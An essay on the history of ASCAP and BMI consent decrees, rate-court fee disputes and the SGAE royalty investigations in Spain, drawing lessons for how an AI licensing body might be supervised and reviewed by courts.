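ASCAP has left an unusually full record, though one institution is not a representative sample. Federal judges have supervised it since 1941, and its consent decree has had three major revisions, while BMI's has had two. Most of the revisions responded to something the previous version had failed to prevent, so they show which rules worked on a licensing body that is hard to bypass, and how long it took to replace the ones that didn't.

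### The boycott of 1941

American composers have held performance rights since 1897, but could seldom enforce them alone. Manne, Morris and Stout (2019), in *Comments of the International Center for Law and Economics*, trace ASCAP to 1914, when a group of composers and publishers, most of them from New York's Tin Pan Alley, joined to collect performance fees. By 1941 ASCAP's songs accounted for roughly 98 percent of music performances, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* (2000). Songwriters who thought ASCAP was underpaying them could leave, but would then have had to enforce their rights on their own against bars and radio stations across the country.

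In 1940 ASCAP announced that it would more than double its fees for radio stations, which were already paying 5 percent of their advertising revenue. Many stations stopped playing its songs at the start of 1941, according to the Radio Music License Committee and Digital Media Association (2019), which represent some 10,000 radio stations and the largest streaming services. The stations instead played music whose copyright had expired and songs from the small catalogue of BMI, their own new society.

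On February 5, 1941, the Justice Department charged ASCAP and its board with criminal violations of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It filed a civil suit with the same allegations three weeks later, and a judge approved the consent decree on March 4. Nine days after that, ASCAP, its president and all its directors accepted criminal convictions without contesting the charges. BMI agreed to its own decree the same year.

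Later in 1941 ASCAP settled for 2.25 percent from local stations, a rate that lasted for nearly two decades. The stations' boycott probably deserves at least as much credit for that rate as the decree, to which the radio and streaming groups attribute it. The boycott had shown that stations could stay on the air without ASCAP, and the decree did not yet include any way of setting a fee. Few of ASCAP's other customers could have tried a boycott, since a bar can hardly vet every song its band plays. An AI lab that boycotted a mandatory licensing body would only shut itself out of the market.

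### Five revisions

A dispute over cinema licensing led to the 1950 revision of the ASCAP decree. ASCAP had forbidden its members to sell performance rights directly to film producers, who already had to negotiate with those members for the right to put a song in a film. In *Alden-Rochelle v. ASCAP* (1948), a federal court saw no gain in efficiency from ASCAP's involvement and barred it from licensing cinemas. The government and ASCAP then rewrote the decree. The new decree kept that ban, extended some of the radio rules to television, made it easier for rival societies to recruit ASCAP's members, and created the rate court. A separate decree ended exclusive deals between ASCAP and foreign societies, which the government said had kept BMI from competing.

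Complaints from ASCAP's members about how the society treated them prompted the 1960 revision. The new order specified how ASCAP had to survey performances, divide its revenue and allocate votes. It also required ASCAP to set up a board to hear members' disputes, and to submit certain changes in its payment rules to the Justice Department or the court.

Broadcasters had founded BMI to escape a monopoly, but in 1964 the Department of Justice sued it, accusing BMI and the broadcasters of combining to monopolise the rights to broadcast music. The 1966 decree that settled the case required BMI to offer several kinds of licence, but its customers had no rate court until a 1994 amendment gave them one, 44 years after ASCAP's customers got theirs. According to the radio and streaming groups, the amendment also obliged BMI to license anyone who asked.

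By 2000 the Justice Department had found many faults in ASCAP's decree. The decree's drafters had not foreseen the internet, and ASCAP had fought the cable industry in court until 1992 over whether cable channels were "telecasting" networks. Some fee cases had lasted a decade or more, although the licences in dispute ran for only five years. The 2001 version covers online services and any later technology that transmits programmes in a similar way. It normally gives the parties a year to prepare a fee case for trial. It also repeals the 1960 rules on members, which the Department had come to consider useless.

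### What the clauses do

The table lists the conduct the government alleged in 1941 alongside the rules of 2001. It draws on the Department's memorandum and a comparison ASCAP (2019) made when it asked the government to end the decree.

| Clause | Alleged conduct in 1941 | Rule since 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive rights | Members could license their songs only through ASCAP | Members may also license their songs themselves or through an agent |
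| Licence on request | ASCAP refused or withdrew licences when users protested its fees | ASCAP must license any user who asks, unless the user owes it undisputed fees |
| Equal treatment | Radio stations owned by newspapers got better terms than others | Similar users get the same fees and terms |
| Alternatives to the blanket licence | Users had to pay for every ASCAP song or none | Broadcasters and many online services can pay according to how much ASCAP music they use |
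| Open membership | Songwriters needed five published works, and publishers needed the board's approval | Any writer or publisher who meets minimal criteria can join |
| Voting and distribution | Large publishers controlled the society and favoured themselves in its payments | No detailed rules; the 2001 decree relies mainly on members' freedom to leave |

The clause on non-exclusive rights lets users bypass ASCAP, but a blanket licence removes the reason to do so. A television station that licenses one song directly from its writer still owes ASCAP the full blanket fee. The decree therefore requires ASCAP to offer broadcasters a per-programme licence, under which a station pays only for programmes containing ASCAP music that it has not licensed elsewhere.

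In the Department's example, a station broadcasts ten programmes, eight of them with ASCAP music, and a blanket licence would cost it $80,000. The per-programme fee should then be $10,000, so that a station that changes nothing pays the same under either licence, apart from an administrative charge. If the station buys the music for three of the eight programmes directly from songwriters, for $6,000 per programme, it pays ASCAP $50,000 and the songwriters $18,000, and saves $12,000. With a blanket licence, the same purchases would have raised its total bill to $98,000.

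The first decree, in 1941, required ASCAP to offer radio stations a per-programme licence as an alternative to the blanket licence. For decades ASCAP made this option unattractive by asking for much higher rates than for the blanket licence and adding administrative fees and burdensome reporting requirements. In 1994 a court found that ASCAP wanted to keep the per-programme licence "technically available but practically illusory". The parties didn't write down how the two prices should compare until 2001. Even then, the Justice Department expected that most users would still need ASCAP for some of their music, because a station can't replace the songs in a programme that someone else has already recorded.

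A user has a right to a licence on request and can play ASCAP's songs as soon as it applies. If the two sides disagree about the fee, the user pays only an interim fee set by the court until the dispute is over, so ASCAP cannot win by delaying. An AI licensing body could not let a lab release a dangerous model while the lab's application was pending, so the body would need to face some other penalty for delay.

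Equal treatment depends on deciding which music users are similar. The 2001 text, as published by the Department of Justice, lists factors for comparing users in the same industry, including how they use music, what it costs ASCAP to serve them, whether they compete with each other, and where their revenue comes from. A similar clause would also make it harder for an AI licensing body to favour a friendly lab. But ASCAP can compare one bar with thousands of others, while an AI body would have only a few frontier labs to compare, and each could argue that its model was unlike the rest.

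The decree also deals with opacity. ASCAP's official list of its songs used to be a huge paper card catalogue in New York, so users often couldn't tell whether they were playing ASCAP music. Since 2001 ASCAP has had to keep an electronic list, and it may not sue anyone for performing a song that was missing from the list at the time. This gives it a financial reason to keep the list complete. The list may not settle arguments over market share, though. In 2019 the radio and streaming groups complained that the shares of a service's performances claimed by the societies sometimes added up to well over 100 percent.

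The failure of the rules on distribution matters more for AI. After 1960 ASCAP made more than 30 changes to its payment formula and rules. The Justice Department reviewed them but almost never objected, because it had no principled way to compare the value of different kinds of performance. When members complained, ASCAP often cited the Department's review as proof that its payments were fair. If a federal agency had to approve an AI licensing body's tests without a standard for judging them, the body could likewise cite that approval as proof that its tests were sound.

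The 2001 decree was meant to replace this review with competition. Members would be able to leave at the end of any year without penalty, and ASCAP would have to base its payments mainly on an objective count of performances. But ASCAP did not want to make it easier for its members to join BMI than for BMI's to join ASCAP, so these rules were to take effect only once BMI's decree contained similar ones. BMI's decree has not changed since 1994, so the rules have apparently never come into force. Songwriters have had to rely on a weaker fallback, a five-year limit on membership agreements.

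### Why the blanket licence is legal

The television network CBS challenged the whole arrangement in a private antitrust suit, arguing that competitors who sell their songs together at one price are fixing prices. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal per se, meaning that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm to competition. Under the alternative, the rule of reason, a court weighs an arrangement's benefits to competition against its harms.

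The trial court dismissed the suit, holding that CBS could have bought rights directly from songwriters. An appeals court disagreed and found the blanket licence illegal per se. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that the blanket licence was a different product from the songs in it, because it let a user play any of them immediately, which no single songwriter could offer. Someone had to set a price for this product, and pooling the rights spared thousands of users from negotiating with thousands of owners. The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled in 1980 that CBS had not proved any restraint of competition.

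How far the decision depended on the decrees is still disputed. In its statement closing a later review, the Department of Justice (2016) stressed the Court's recognition that the decrees limited the societies' market power. Manne and colleagues regard that point as a secondary argument, added after the Court had already justified the licence on other grounds. Either way, the freedom to deal directly with songwriters, which the decrees protected, mattered a good deal. AI labs that ran a joint testing service might also claim to offer something none of them could provide alone, but an agreement among them to slow down would be harder to describe as a new product.

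### Digital rights and shared songs

When streaming grew, some large publishers wanted to keep ASCAP and BMI as their agents for bars and radio while negotiating directly with streaming services such as Pandora, where they expected to get higher rates. In 2013 both rate courts refused to allow this arrangement, known as partial withdrawal. The BMI court held that the decree requires BMI to offer every song in its repertory to every applicant. In 2015 a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about ASCAP. A publisher could still leave a society, but it couldn't have the society license its songs to bars while withholding the same songs from streaming services.

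ASCAP and BMI asked the Justice Department to change this, and in 2014 it opened a review. The review soon raised an older question that the industry had avoided, which was what each society's licence covers when a member of ASCAP and a member of BMI write a song together. Under full-work licensing, a bar with a licence from either society may play the song, so the two licences are substitutes for that song. Under fractional licensing, each society licenses only its own member's share, so the bar needs both licences and they are complements.

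Most large users had never needed to know which system they were under, because they bought licences from all the main societies and paid each according to its share of the songs. But shared songs were becoming the norm. The radio and streaming groups cite a count in which the average top-ten hit had 1.87 writers in the 1960s and 4.07 in the 2010s.

In August 2016 the Department concluded that the decrees had always required full-work licences. The decrees entitle users to perform "works" or "compositions", and the Supreme Court had defended the blanket licence because it gave immediate access to them. Fractional licensing would also have let the owner of a small share withhold it and demand a high price from anyone who wanted to play the song. A film producer can then choose another song, but a bar playing the radio may have to turn it off. The bar also couldn't easily check its rights,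 because there was no authoritative list of who owned each song. The Department gave the societies a year to comply. They would have to drop songs whose owners had agreed not to license each other's shares, unless the owners changed their contracts.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, welcomed this reading as good for competition. BMI took the question to the judge who oversaw its decree, and won within six weeks. In *United States v. Broadcast Music, Inc* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the decree did not regulate whether a licence to a shared song had to cover all the shares. The decree did deal expressly with offering songs to every applicant, which had decided the Pandora case. An appeals court agreed with the ruling. The Department had strong practical arguments for its reading, but the rule it wanted was not in the old decree.

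BMI's victory also shows the value of having a court above the enforcer. The Department misread the decree even though it was outside the institution and didn't share its financial interests. The error was corrected quickly because BMI could go to a judge who already knew the case.

### An old rule broken

In 2016, ASCAP acknowledged a settlement over breaking the 1941 ban on exclusive contracts. The Department of Justice had asked a court to hold ASCAP in contempt in its *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause*, filed that May. Government lawyers had found about 150 contracts that gave ASCAP exclusive rights from songwriters, composers and publishers, according to Courthouse News Service's *Feds Nail Arts Licensing Group on Exclusive Deals* (2016). About 100 had already ended on their own.

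ASCAP agreed to pay $1.75 million, and the court approved the settlement in June. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Settlement Agreement and Order* (2016) barred further exclusive agreements and closed the government's case over the breach. The payment was small for ASCAP, which had collected more than $560 million in 1999, or about $1.5 million a day. DisCo's *On Heels of DOJ Antitrust Contempt Action*, a post on a technology-industry blog, pointed out that less than a week after agreeing to pay, ASCAP was asking Congress to loosen the decree.

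A penalty of this size would not deter a company that expected to gain much from a breach. The case also suggests that long supervision doesn't guarantee compliance. Most of the contracts had expired before the government acted, so the clause protected nobody from them while they were in force.

### Protection or relic

The Department opened another review in 2019, as part of a wider effort to end more than 1,000 old antitrust judgments. For about forty years its policy had been to limit new decrees to ten years. ASCAP argued that much of what the 1941 complaint attacked would no longer be presumed illegal. Courts now accept many exclusive contracts and price differences unless someone shows that they harm competition, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that charging a monopoly price is not unlawful in itself. ASCAP also pointed out that it faced competitors not bound by any decree and customers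 as large as Google and Amazon. BMI had already called its own decree outdated in *Public Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2014).

Manne and colleagues also wanted the decrees to end. They argued that fixed rules fit badly with a changing market, and that the societies' bargaining power comes mostly from copyright rather than pooling, since a broadcaster that needs nearly every popular song would have to deal with the owners anyway. This is a reasonable point about broadcasters, but if owners priced their songs separately, a station could play more of the cheaper ones, and pooling removes that option.

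Music users wanted to keep the decrees' protections. The Television Music License Committee (2019) warned that without them, stations would have to pay whatever the societies asked or shut down. *Comments of Steven R. Peterson*, published by the broadcasters' association, explained why these decrees had outlived so many others. A typical decree ends some harmful conduct, and the market then recovers and no longer needs it. The music market had not recovered, and the societies still sold large pools of songs that users could not do without. The radio and streaming groups said they would accept a statute in place of the decrees if it took effect before the decrees ended.

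ASCAP's legal argument partly supports its opponents, because if the law now lets a monopolist charge what it likes, the decree may be the only thing protecting bars from much higher fees. ASCAP's proposal was also less drastic than its criticism, since it would have kept non-exclusive rights, licences on request, the rate court and alternatives to the blanket licence for a transitional period. The two sides largely agreed about which clauses mattered but disagreed about whether users would still need them in a few years.

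Nearly all of these witnesses had money at stake. Legal scholars had less, but they were also divided. In *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*, Noti-Victor and Tang examined the rate-court decisions and concluded that the system was not obsolete, because companies kept turning to it, especially when new technologies arrived. They favor extending the model to other concentrated copyright industries, partly because judges set prices only when negotiations fail.

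The Department received more than 800 comments and closed the review in January 2021 without changing the decrees. In *Statement of the Department of Justice*, Delrahim (2021), the head of the Antitrust Division, was openly sympathetic to songwriters and wrote that perpetual decrees were not the answer. But he also acknowledged that many users relied on the decrees and that ASCAP and BMI still had about 90 percent of the market. In *An Open Letter*, Matthews and O'Neill (2021), the heads of the two societies, were disappointed by the outcome but encouraged by his reasoning. A 2018 law has also made ending the decrees politically harder by requiring the Department to notify Congress before it tries.

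The decrees were still in use in 2025. Radio stations and BMI settled a fee case that year under BMI's decree, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Final Order* (2025) records. In its *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025) to the Copyright Office, ASCAP still described songwriters as some of the country's most heavily regulated business owners.

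This history is good evidence that outside supervision of a chokepoint can last for generations, but it reveals little about how much the supervision achieved, because ASCAP has operated under a decree since 1941 and nobody knows what it would have charged without one. Change was slow because major revisions usually needed the consent of the supervised society. This let ASCAP make its members' freedom to leave depend on BMI. A law creating an AI licensing body could avoid this problem by letting the supervisor change the rules without the body's consent, subject to court review.

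A single licensing body for AI would still need continuing supervision. Cinema owners, dissatisfied members and government lawyers forced most of the changes in ASCAP's decree, and the exclusive contracts of the 2010s lasted until the Justice Department took action against them. Delrahim recommended a review every five years. The next one would have been due in January 2026, but the Department does not appear to have opened it.

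## Fee disputes in the rate courts

The consent decrees do not set fees, so judges have had to decide what is reasonable in each dispute. A case that reaches judgment usually yields three useful figures: what the user offered, what the society asked for and what the judge set.

### How a case runs

BMI's decree, like ASCAP's, lets a business play the songs as soon as it applies. BMI then has 90 days to name the fee it considers reasonable. Either side can ask the court for an interim fee during negotiations and, if the negotiations fail, for a final fee that applies from the date of the application. An appeals court described these steps in a February 2026 opinion, which BMI included in its *Appendix* (2026) when it asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The rest of ASCAP's procedure is much the same.

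The right to play music first and settle the price later stops a society from threatening a lawsuit against anyone who rejects its terms. The Television Music License Committee calls that tactic "gun to the head" licensing. The committee's members had no rate court to turn to in their dispute with SESAC, a smaller society that no decree covers. They spent more than five years and $16 million on an antitrust suit before SESAC agreed to similar limits.

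At trial, the society must prove that its fee is reasonable. If it fails, the judge sets a fee based on all the evidence. The legal test is the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, each independent and acting in its own interest. The appeals court gave three reasons why nobody can look this price up. First, there is no competitive market in blanket licences. Second, letting one more concert hall play the same songs costs a society nothing, so the textbook competitive price would be zero, which would leave songwriters unpaid. Third, when both sides have market power, as BMI and the big concert promoters do, economic theory yields a range of possible prices instead of a single one.

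Judges work from comparable deals, known as benchmarks. A good benchmark covers a similar right, involves similar parties in similar economic circumstances, and comes from a reasonably competitive market. Appeal judges accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide for themselves whether the benchmarks were comparable.

Until 2018, a single judge heard all of a society's fee cases. During the streaming disputes, Denise Cote heard ASCAP's and Louis Stanton heard BMI's. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 changed this, as iHeartMedia (2019), a large radio company, noted in its defence of the decrees. New fee petitions now go at random to a judge who does not supervise either decree, while the supervising judges still interpret the decrees. Random assignment prevents one judge's view of music from shaping prices across an industry for decades, but it also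 means that judges have less experience with these cases. Noti-Victor and Tang credit some of the court's better decisions to judges who knew copyright well. They propose writing criteria for fees into any future decrees, so that fees depend less on which judge hears the case.

### Fees sought and fees set

The table lists the main modern cases. Most of the figures come from an appendix by Noti-Victor and Tang, which leaves out BMI's case against Pandora.

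| Case | User's offer | Society's demand | Court's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP and DMX, 2010 | $10.74 per location, plus a $3 floor fee | $49 per location | DMX's offer |
| BMI and DMX, 2010 | $11.32 per location, plus a floor fee | $41.81 per location | $18.91 per location, with a floor fee of $8.66 |
| ASCAP and MobiTV, 2010 | About $300,000 for 2003–2009 | About $41 million for 2003–2011 | MobiTV's formula |
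| ASCAP and Pandora, 2014 | 1.7% of revenue | 1.85%, rising to 3% | 1.85% |
| BMI and Pandora, 2015 | 1.75% of revenue | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| BMI and concert promoters, 2023 | 0.21% to 0.275% of ticket sales | 0.8% of a wider revenue base | 0.5% of a wider base, until an appeals court vacated it in 2026 |

DMX, which supplied background music to shops and restaurants, had bought rights to many songs directly from publishers. It wanted the societies to reduce its bill for each song it licensed that way. The floor fee was the part it would owe even if it licensed every song directly. DMX's purchases gave the judges prices from deals that no society had negotiated, which they usually lacked. Both judges relied on those prices and set fees far below what ASCAP and BMI had asked for.

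MobiTV sent television and music channels to mobile phones. ASCAP and MobiTV both proposed a rate of 2.5 percent for audio channels, but they disagreed about which revenue it should apply to. ASCAP wanted to start from the phone companies' retail revenue, which exceeded $54 billion, and then adjust for how much music customers used. MobiTV wanted to start from wholesale payments for the channels. ASCAP's demand per year of licence was about a hundred times MobiTV's offer. Judge Cote chose the wholesale figure because the retail price also paid for technology that songwriters had not provided.

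The two Pandora cases suggest how much can depend on the judge. They concerned the same streaming service, overlapping years and catalogues of similar size. Sony and Universal had partially withdrawn from the societies to negotiate higher rates directly with Pandora. Judge Cote distrusted those deals. Sony had refused to give Pandora a list of its songs, so Pandora could not remove them and had to accept Sony's terms, shut down or risk ruinous lawsuits. Judge Cote also thought Pandora owed much of its growth to its own technology, and she refused the rising rates ASCAP had requested. A year later Judge Stanton treated the publishers' direct deals as the best available evidence of a market price, and gave BMI the full rate it had requested. On $100 million of revenue, the two rates differ by $650,000 a year.

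Rate courts have also priced alternatives to the blanket licence. In 1993 ASCAP wanted television stations on a per-programme licence to pay four times the percentage rate of the blanket licence, while the stations offered the blanket rate plus a small administrative charge. The judge chose 140 percent of the blanket fee, but a later ruling set that figure aside. Stations did eventually get a worthwhile per-programme licence, and by 2019 more than 450 local television stations, about a third of the national total, used one, according to iHeartMedia. The owners of those stations had the money to sue and some control over the music in their programmes.

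### One concert tour, several bills

The concert case best shows how a judge uses benchmarks to set a fee. BMI had licensed the North American Concert Promoters Association since 1998. The promoters paid 0.3 percent of ticket sales at venues with fewer than 10,000 seats and 0.15 percent at larger ones, or about 0.21 percent overall. Live Nation, AEG and their affiliates now pay about 90 percent of the association's fees to BMI. BMI terminated the old licence at the end of 2013 and petitioned the court in September 2018, after what it called nearly five years of effort (BroadwayWorld, *BMI Files Rate Court Action Against North America Concert Promoters Association*, 2018). The new rules on assigning judges became law about two weeks later, and Judge Stanton kept the case.

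Suppose a tour sells tickets with a total face value of $10 million. It takes another $1.5 million from service fees, VIP packages and other sources that BMI wanted to count. BMI's expert converted each benchmark into a single percentage and adjusted it for the size of the other society's catalogue. These are some of the results, before a 10 percent discount for administrative work:

| Benchmark | Adjusted rate | Bill on ticket sales of $10 million | Bill at the same rate on $11.5 million |
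|---|---|---|---|
| BMI's 2006 deal with the promoters | 0.21% | $21,000 | $24,150 |
| ASCAP's deal with the promoters | 0.27% | $27,000 | $31,050 |
| SESAC's deal with the promoters | 0.40% | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| GMR's deal with Live Nation | 0.63% | $63,000 | $72,450 |
| A deal of SOCAN, the Canadian society | 1.33% | $133,000 | $152,950 |

The adjustment for size is a large source of error. GMR, a small society that no decree covers, holds about 4.5 percent of the market and BMI about 45 percent, so the expert's method multiplies GMR's fee roughly tenfold to get BMI's. The promoters' expert calculated that changing the estimate of GMR's share by four percentage points would double the implied fee for BMI.

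Judge Stanton rejected the foreign deals because BMI had not shown that foreign societies and promoters were in a similar position. The American deals, recalculated for the wider base, ran from 0.21 to 0.54 percent. He set the rate at 0.5 percent and included most of the extra revenue in the base, but not sponsorship. The tour would therefore pay $57,500, or 174 percent more than before. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court overturns BMI rate hike on concert promoters* gives an increase of 138 percent, which covers the rise in the rate but not the wider base.

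The appeals court rejected both the rate and the base. Every American benchmark had used the face value of tickets, and Judge Stanton had given no compelling reason to depart from it. Counting revenue from suites would also have been difficult. AEG's chief executive testified that about 294 of 300 suites are on annual contracts, which usually cover sports as well as concerts. The judge had listed the benchmarks and then set the rate at 0.5 percent without explaining how much weight he gave each one. Six of the twelve deals were nearly identical GMR contracts, so a simple average would count the same price six times. He had also relied on deals with promoters outside the association, who had less bargaining power and paid more.

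BMI argued that it needed the wider base because Live Nation owns Ticketmaster and can move money out of the ticket price and into service fees. The court answered that BMI could ask for a higher percentage of the ticket price instead. A higher percentage can make up for money that has already been moved, but not for fees that a promoter raises after the percentage has been set for a term of several years.

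The court calculated that the four most comparable rates average 0.38 percent, or 0.33 percent if the BMI and ASCAP deals count double. At those rates the tour would pay between $33,000 and $38,000, but the court did not set a fee itself. In a statement on the ruling, BMI (2026) disagreed with much of the opinion but welcomed the court's view that free-market rates can be considered.

That ruling came twelve years after the old licence ended, and it sent the dispute over the replacement back to Judge Stanton. His 2023 decision had come three months after the end of the licence period it priced. He also refused to add interest for the years when promoters paid only the interim fee. Under his rates, the tour in the example would have paid about $21,000 at first and another $36,500 years later, without interest. A user who expects the fee to rise therefore has little reason to hurry. The appeals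 court held that refusing interest was within his discretion, but left him free to reconsider once he had set new rates. Pandora's case against ASCAP was much quicker, taking about three years from petition to appeal.

### Who wins, and who never goes to court

Noti-Victor and Tang looked for every decision in which a rate court was asked to set a fee. They found twelve for ASCAP, over almost eight decades, and four for BMI, over almost three. They compared the fee each side sought with the fee the court set. In just under 40 percent of the cases, the fee matched or came close to the music user's figure, and in just under 30 percent it fell roughly between the two sides' figures. The society got what it asked for in only two cases. Redactions hid the result in two more, and in another the trial judge sided first with the user and then, after an appeal, with BMI.

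These percentages are rough. Two of the twelve ASCAP decisions were about whether the user owed any fee, and two others set only interim fees. BMI's win over Pandora is missing, and the concert decision has since been overturned. With only sixteen cases, reclassifying one changes a percentage by about six points.

A larger problem is that the cases are not representative of ordinary fees. Most disputes end in a deal, as the radio stations' case against BMI did in 2025. If both sides can predict the fee a judge would set, they can agree on it and save the cost of a trial, so the cases that go to trial are those in which they disagreed about the law or had a great deal at stake. The share that users win is therefore little evidence of whether most fees are fair. A society that overcharged every bar by $50 a year might never lose a case, because no bar would sue over $50. The concert trial lasted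 five weeks and needed economists on both sides. The users in the dataset are broadcasters, phone companies, streaming services and other large buyers. A small business benefits mainly when its trade association sues or when an equal-treatment clause extends another user's win to it.

Noti-Victor and Tang see the small number of cases as a success. In their view, neither side wants to risk having a judge set the fee, so the court's existence is enough to produce reasonable deals. They contrast it with the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel that sets certain other music fees every five years and whose proceedings can last until the next round begins. But a court may also hear few cases because it is too expensive to use. They cite Daniel Crane's research on 52 antitrust decrees that kept a court's jurisdiction open. He found only three under which anyone had asked the court to set a fee for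 intellectual property, and two of those were ASCAP's and BMI's.

### Prices made in the court's shadow

If the court influences private deals, those deals are no longer independent evidence of a market price. BMI conceded during the concert case that ASCAP's 2018 deal with the promoters reflected what the parties thought Judge Cote would do. The appeals court still treated that deal as one of the best benchmarks. This is circular, because judges infer the market price from deals that negotiators based on what they expected judges to do. If a judge mistakenly sets a rate of 0.2 percent when free bargaining would have produced 0.3, the next negotiators will settle near 0.2, and the next judge will see deals that seem to confirm the mistaken rate.

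Judge Stanton tried to avoid this circularity by giving weight to the fees of SESAC and GMR, which no rate court sets. The appeals court objected that these societies may have market power of their own. Promoters need their licences too, and their fees are small enough that contesting them may cost more than paying. The court also held that while BMI's decree remains in force, a judge may not assume that BMI's market power has disappeared. A judge must therefore choose between prices the court has influenced and prices that market power may have inflated. Direct deals like DMX's are better evidence, but they require a user who can choose its music in advance.

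The appeals court accepted a modest role for the judge, as a "moderating influence" on the society's bargaining power. In practice, the judge starts from past deals and asks for a good reason to depart from them. This protects users well against a sudden price increase, but would do little to detect a price that had been too high or too low for fifty years.

### From a fee to a refusal

Part of this method would work for an AI licensing body. If the body charged one lab $5 million for a set of tests and another lab $2 million, a judge could ask what extra work the first lab's model had required. If one application took 20 days and a similar one took 90, the judge could ask why. The judge would need records from comparable cases and a body that was required to explain its decisions, but would not need to know how to build an AI model.

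A decision to refuse a license on safety grounds is harder to review than a fee, because there is no market price to compare it with. The decision would rest on test results and a forecast of what people would do with the model. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, including the test questions, and a detailed account of a dangerous answer might itself be dangerous.

Courts already review technical decisions they could not make themselves, by checking the agency's reasons and procedure. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a car safety rule because the agency had not explained why it had failed to consider requiring airbags alone. Secrecy does not always prevent review either. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company ordered on national security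 grounds to sell its wind farms was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In the concert appeal, too, the judges did not claim to know the right fee, but they could tell that Judge Stanton had not explained how he got from his list of benchmarks to 0.5 percent. A court could similarly return a refusal to an AI body that listed seven test results without explaining why together they showed an unacceptable danger.

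This is a good answer to the claim that judges would be useless, but it offers less than a rate court does. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A biased body with competent lawyers could probably write reasons that survive such review. The remedy is also weaker, because a court can let a bar keep playing music during a fee dispute but could not safely let a lab release the disputed model during an appeal. The concert appeal took 21 months from oral argument to decision, and a model kept off the market for that long would probably be obsolete.

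Comparison can also reveal that a body treated one lab worse than its rivals, but not that it was too lenient with all of them, because every approval will look consistent with the last. In a rate court, the society will appeal if the fee is too low and the user will appeal if it is too high. When an AI body wrongly approves a dangerous model, however, the lab has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know about the error or may be unable to show a court that it has harmed them. Most lawsuits would therefore come from labs that had been refused, which would give a body that disliked being sued a reason to approve.

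## Investigations into how collecting societies paid out royalties

A rate court decides what a bar or a broadcaster pays, but not which songwriters get the money. Since 2001, ASCAP's decree has mostly left that decision to the society and its members. The best evidence of what can go wrong when societies distribute royalties comes from abroad, where police, auditors and journalists have investigated several of them.

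The fullest record concerns Spain's SGAE (Sociedad General de Autores y Editores), which has about 120,000 members, including songwriters, publishers and film-makers. Spanish courts have investigated people connected with it in two large criminal cases. The first ended in acquittals, which shows that a police raid does not establish guilt.

### The raid of 2011

On July 1, 2011, the Guardia Civil entered SGAE's headquarters in Madrid and arrested nine people, including Eduardo "Teddy" Bautista, the society's long-time head. Suspicion centred on SGAE's digital subsidiary, SDAE. According to *Korupcja w stowarzyszeniu praw autorskich*, a summary on a Polish government anti-corruption site, investigators believed that SDAE had paid a consultancy controlled by SDAE's own director for services that were never provided. The court order on Bautista's release, which El Punt Avui published, shows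 that prosecutors asked at that stage only that he and two colleagues hand in their passports.

Prosecutors later sought sentences of between two and twelve and a half years. Roughly a decade after the arrests, Spain's National Court acquitted Bautista and nine other defendants. Vidal's *Auren secures acquittal for part of the defendants* reports that the court found the prosecution had not proved its account of the contracts, or shown that the defendants acted outside SGAE's governing bodies, whose decisions they had carried out. SGAE had also withdrawn its criminal complaint and then its civil claim, because it did not consider itself harmed.

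Nobody proved fraud in the case, but the court's reasoning still matters for any institution whose board might be captured. A prosecutor will find it hard to show that officials betrayed an organisation that approved their decisions and says it lost nothing. Personal expenses are much easier to prosecute than a bad contract that the board has signed. *Police raid HQ of Spanish collecting society* (Cooke, 2017) reports that the only senior SGAE official to go to jail after the 2011 investigation was its former head of lobbying, who had charged drugs and prostitutes to the society.

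### Paid for music that few people heard

The second investigation concerned *la rueda*, "the wheel". In *SGAE*, a critical book about the society, LeGardon and García Aristegui (2017) complain that people use the name for two different things. One was a way for broadcasters to recover part of their music bill through night-time broadcasts of music they controlled, which was controversial but not in itself fraudulent. The other was an alleged fraud based on that practice.

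Television provided almost half of SGAE's income. Broadcasters had blanket licences, so their bills didn't rise when they played more music. SGAE divided the money among the works they broadcast, but its rules did not adequately tie the payment for a time slot to audience size. In 2007 the channel Telecinco began showing orchestral pieces by living composers in the small hours. Telecinco, and later its rival Antena 3, set up music publishing companies, which collected a share of the royalties on the music they published.

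El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE* reports that before a reform in 2015, about 70 percent of television music royalties went to pieces broadcast at night to about 1 percent of the audience. If a typical broadcaster paid SGAE €10 million a year, then, ignoring SGAE's running costs, €7 million would go to the night-time music and €3 million to everything else. Per viewer, the night-time music would earn about 230 times as much. If the broadcaster's publishing company took half of the night-time royalties, the broadcaster would get back €3.5 million. Its bill would be the same either way, so the loss would fall on the composers whose music most viewers heard.

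The alleged fraud went further, and investigators and journalists have described it in roughly these steps:

1. A participant took an old piece that was out of copyright, changed little or nothing, and registered it with SGAE as a new arrangement. Police documents mention Mozart and Vivaldi, according to Torial's *CISAC Expels Spanish Rights Society SGAE After Complaints Of 'Unfair Practices'*.
2. To avoid attention, participants spread the registrations among their mothers, children and pets.
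3. Musicians performed the piece for the cameras. Some were conservatory students who had accepted an offer to appear on television, as Malay Mail (2020) reported in a Reuters story.
4. The participants paid television producers to broadcast the recording late at night. Some television executives allegedly received a writer's credit, and so a share of the royalties.
5. SGAE paid out, and the people behind the recording divided the money.

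Orchestral music suited the purpose because a fake arrangement of a symphony is easy to make and hard to detect. It was also financially attractive, because publishers of some editions of out-of-copyright works were exempt from the usual rule limiting them to half the royalties. LeGardon and García Aristegui write that the people who prepared the scores got a flat payment, while all the rights went to a particular businessman or publisher.

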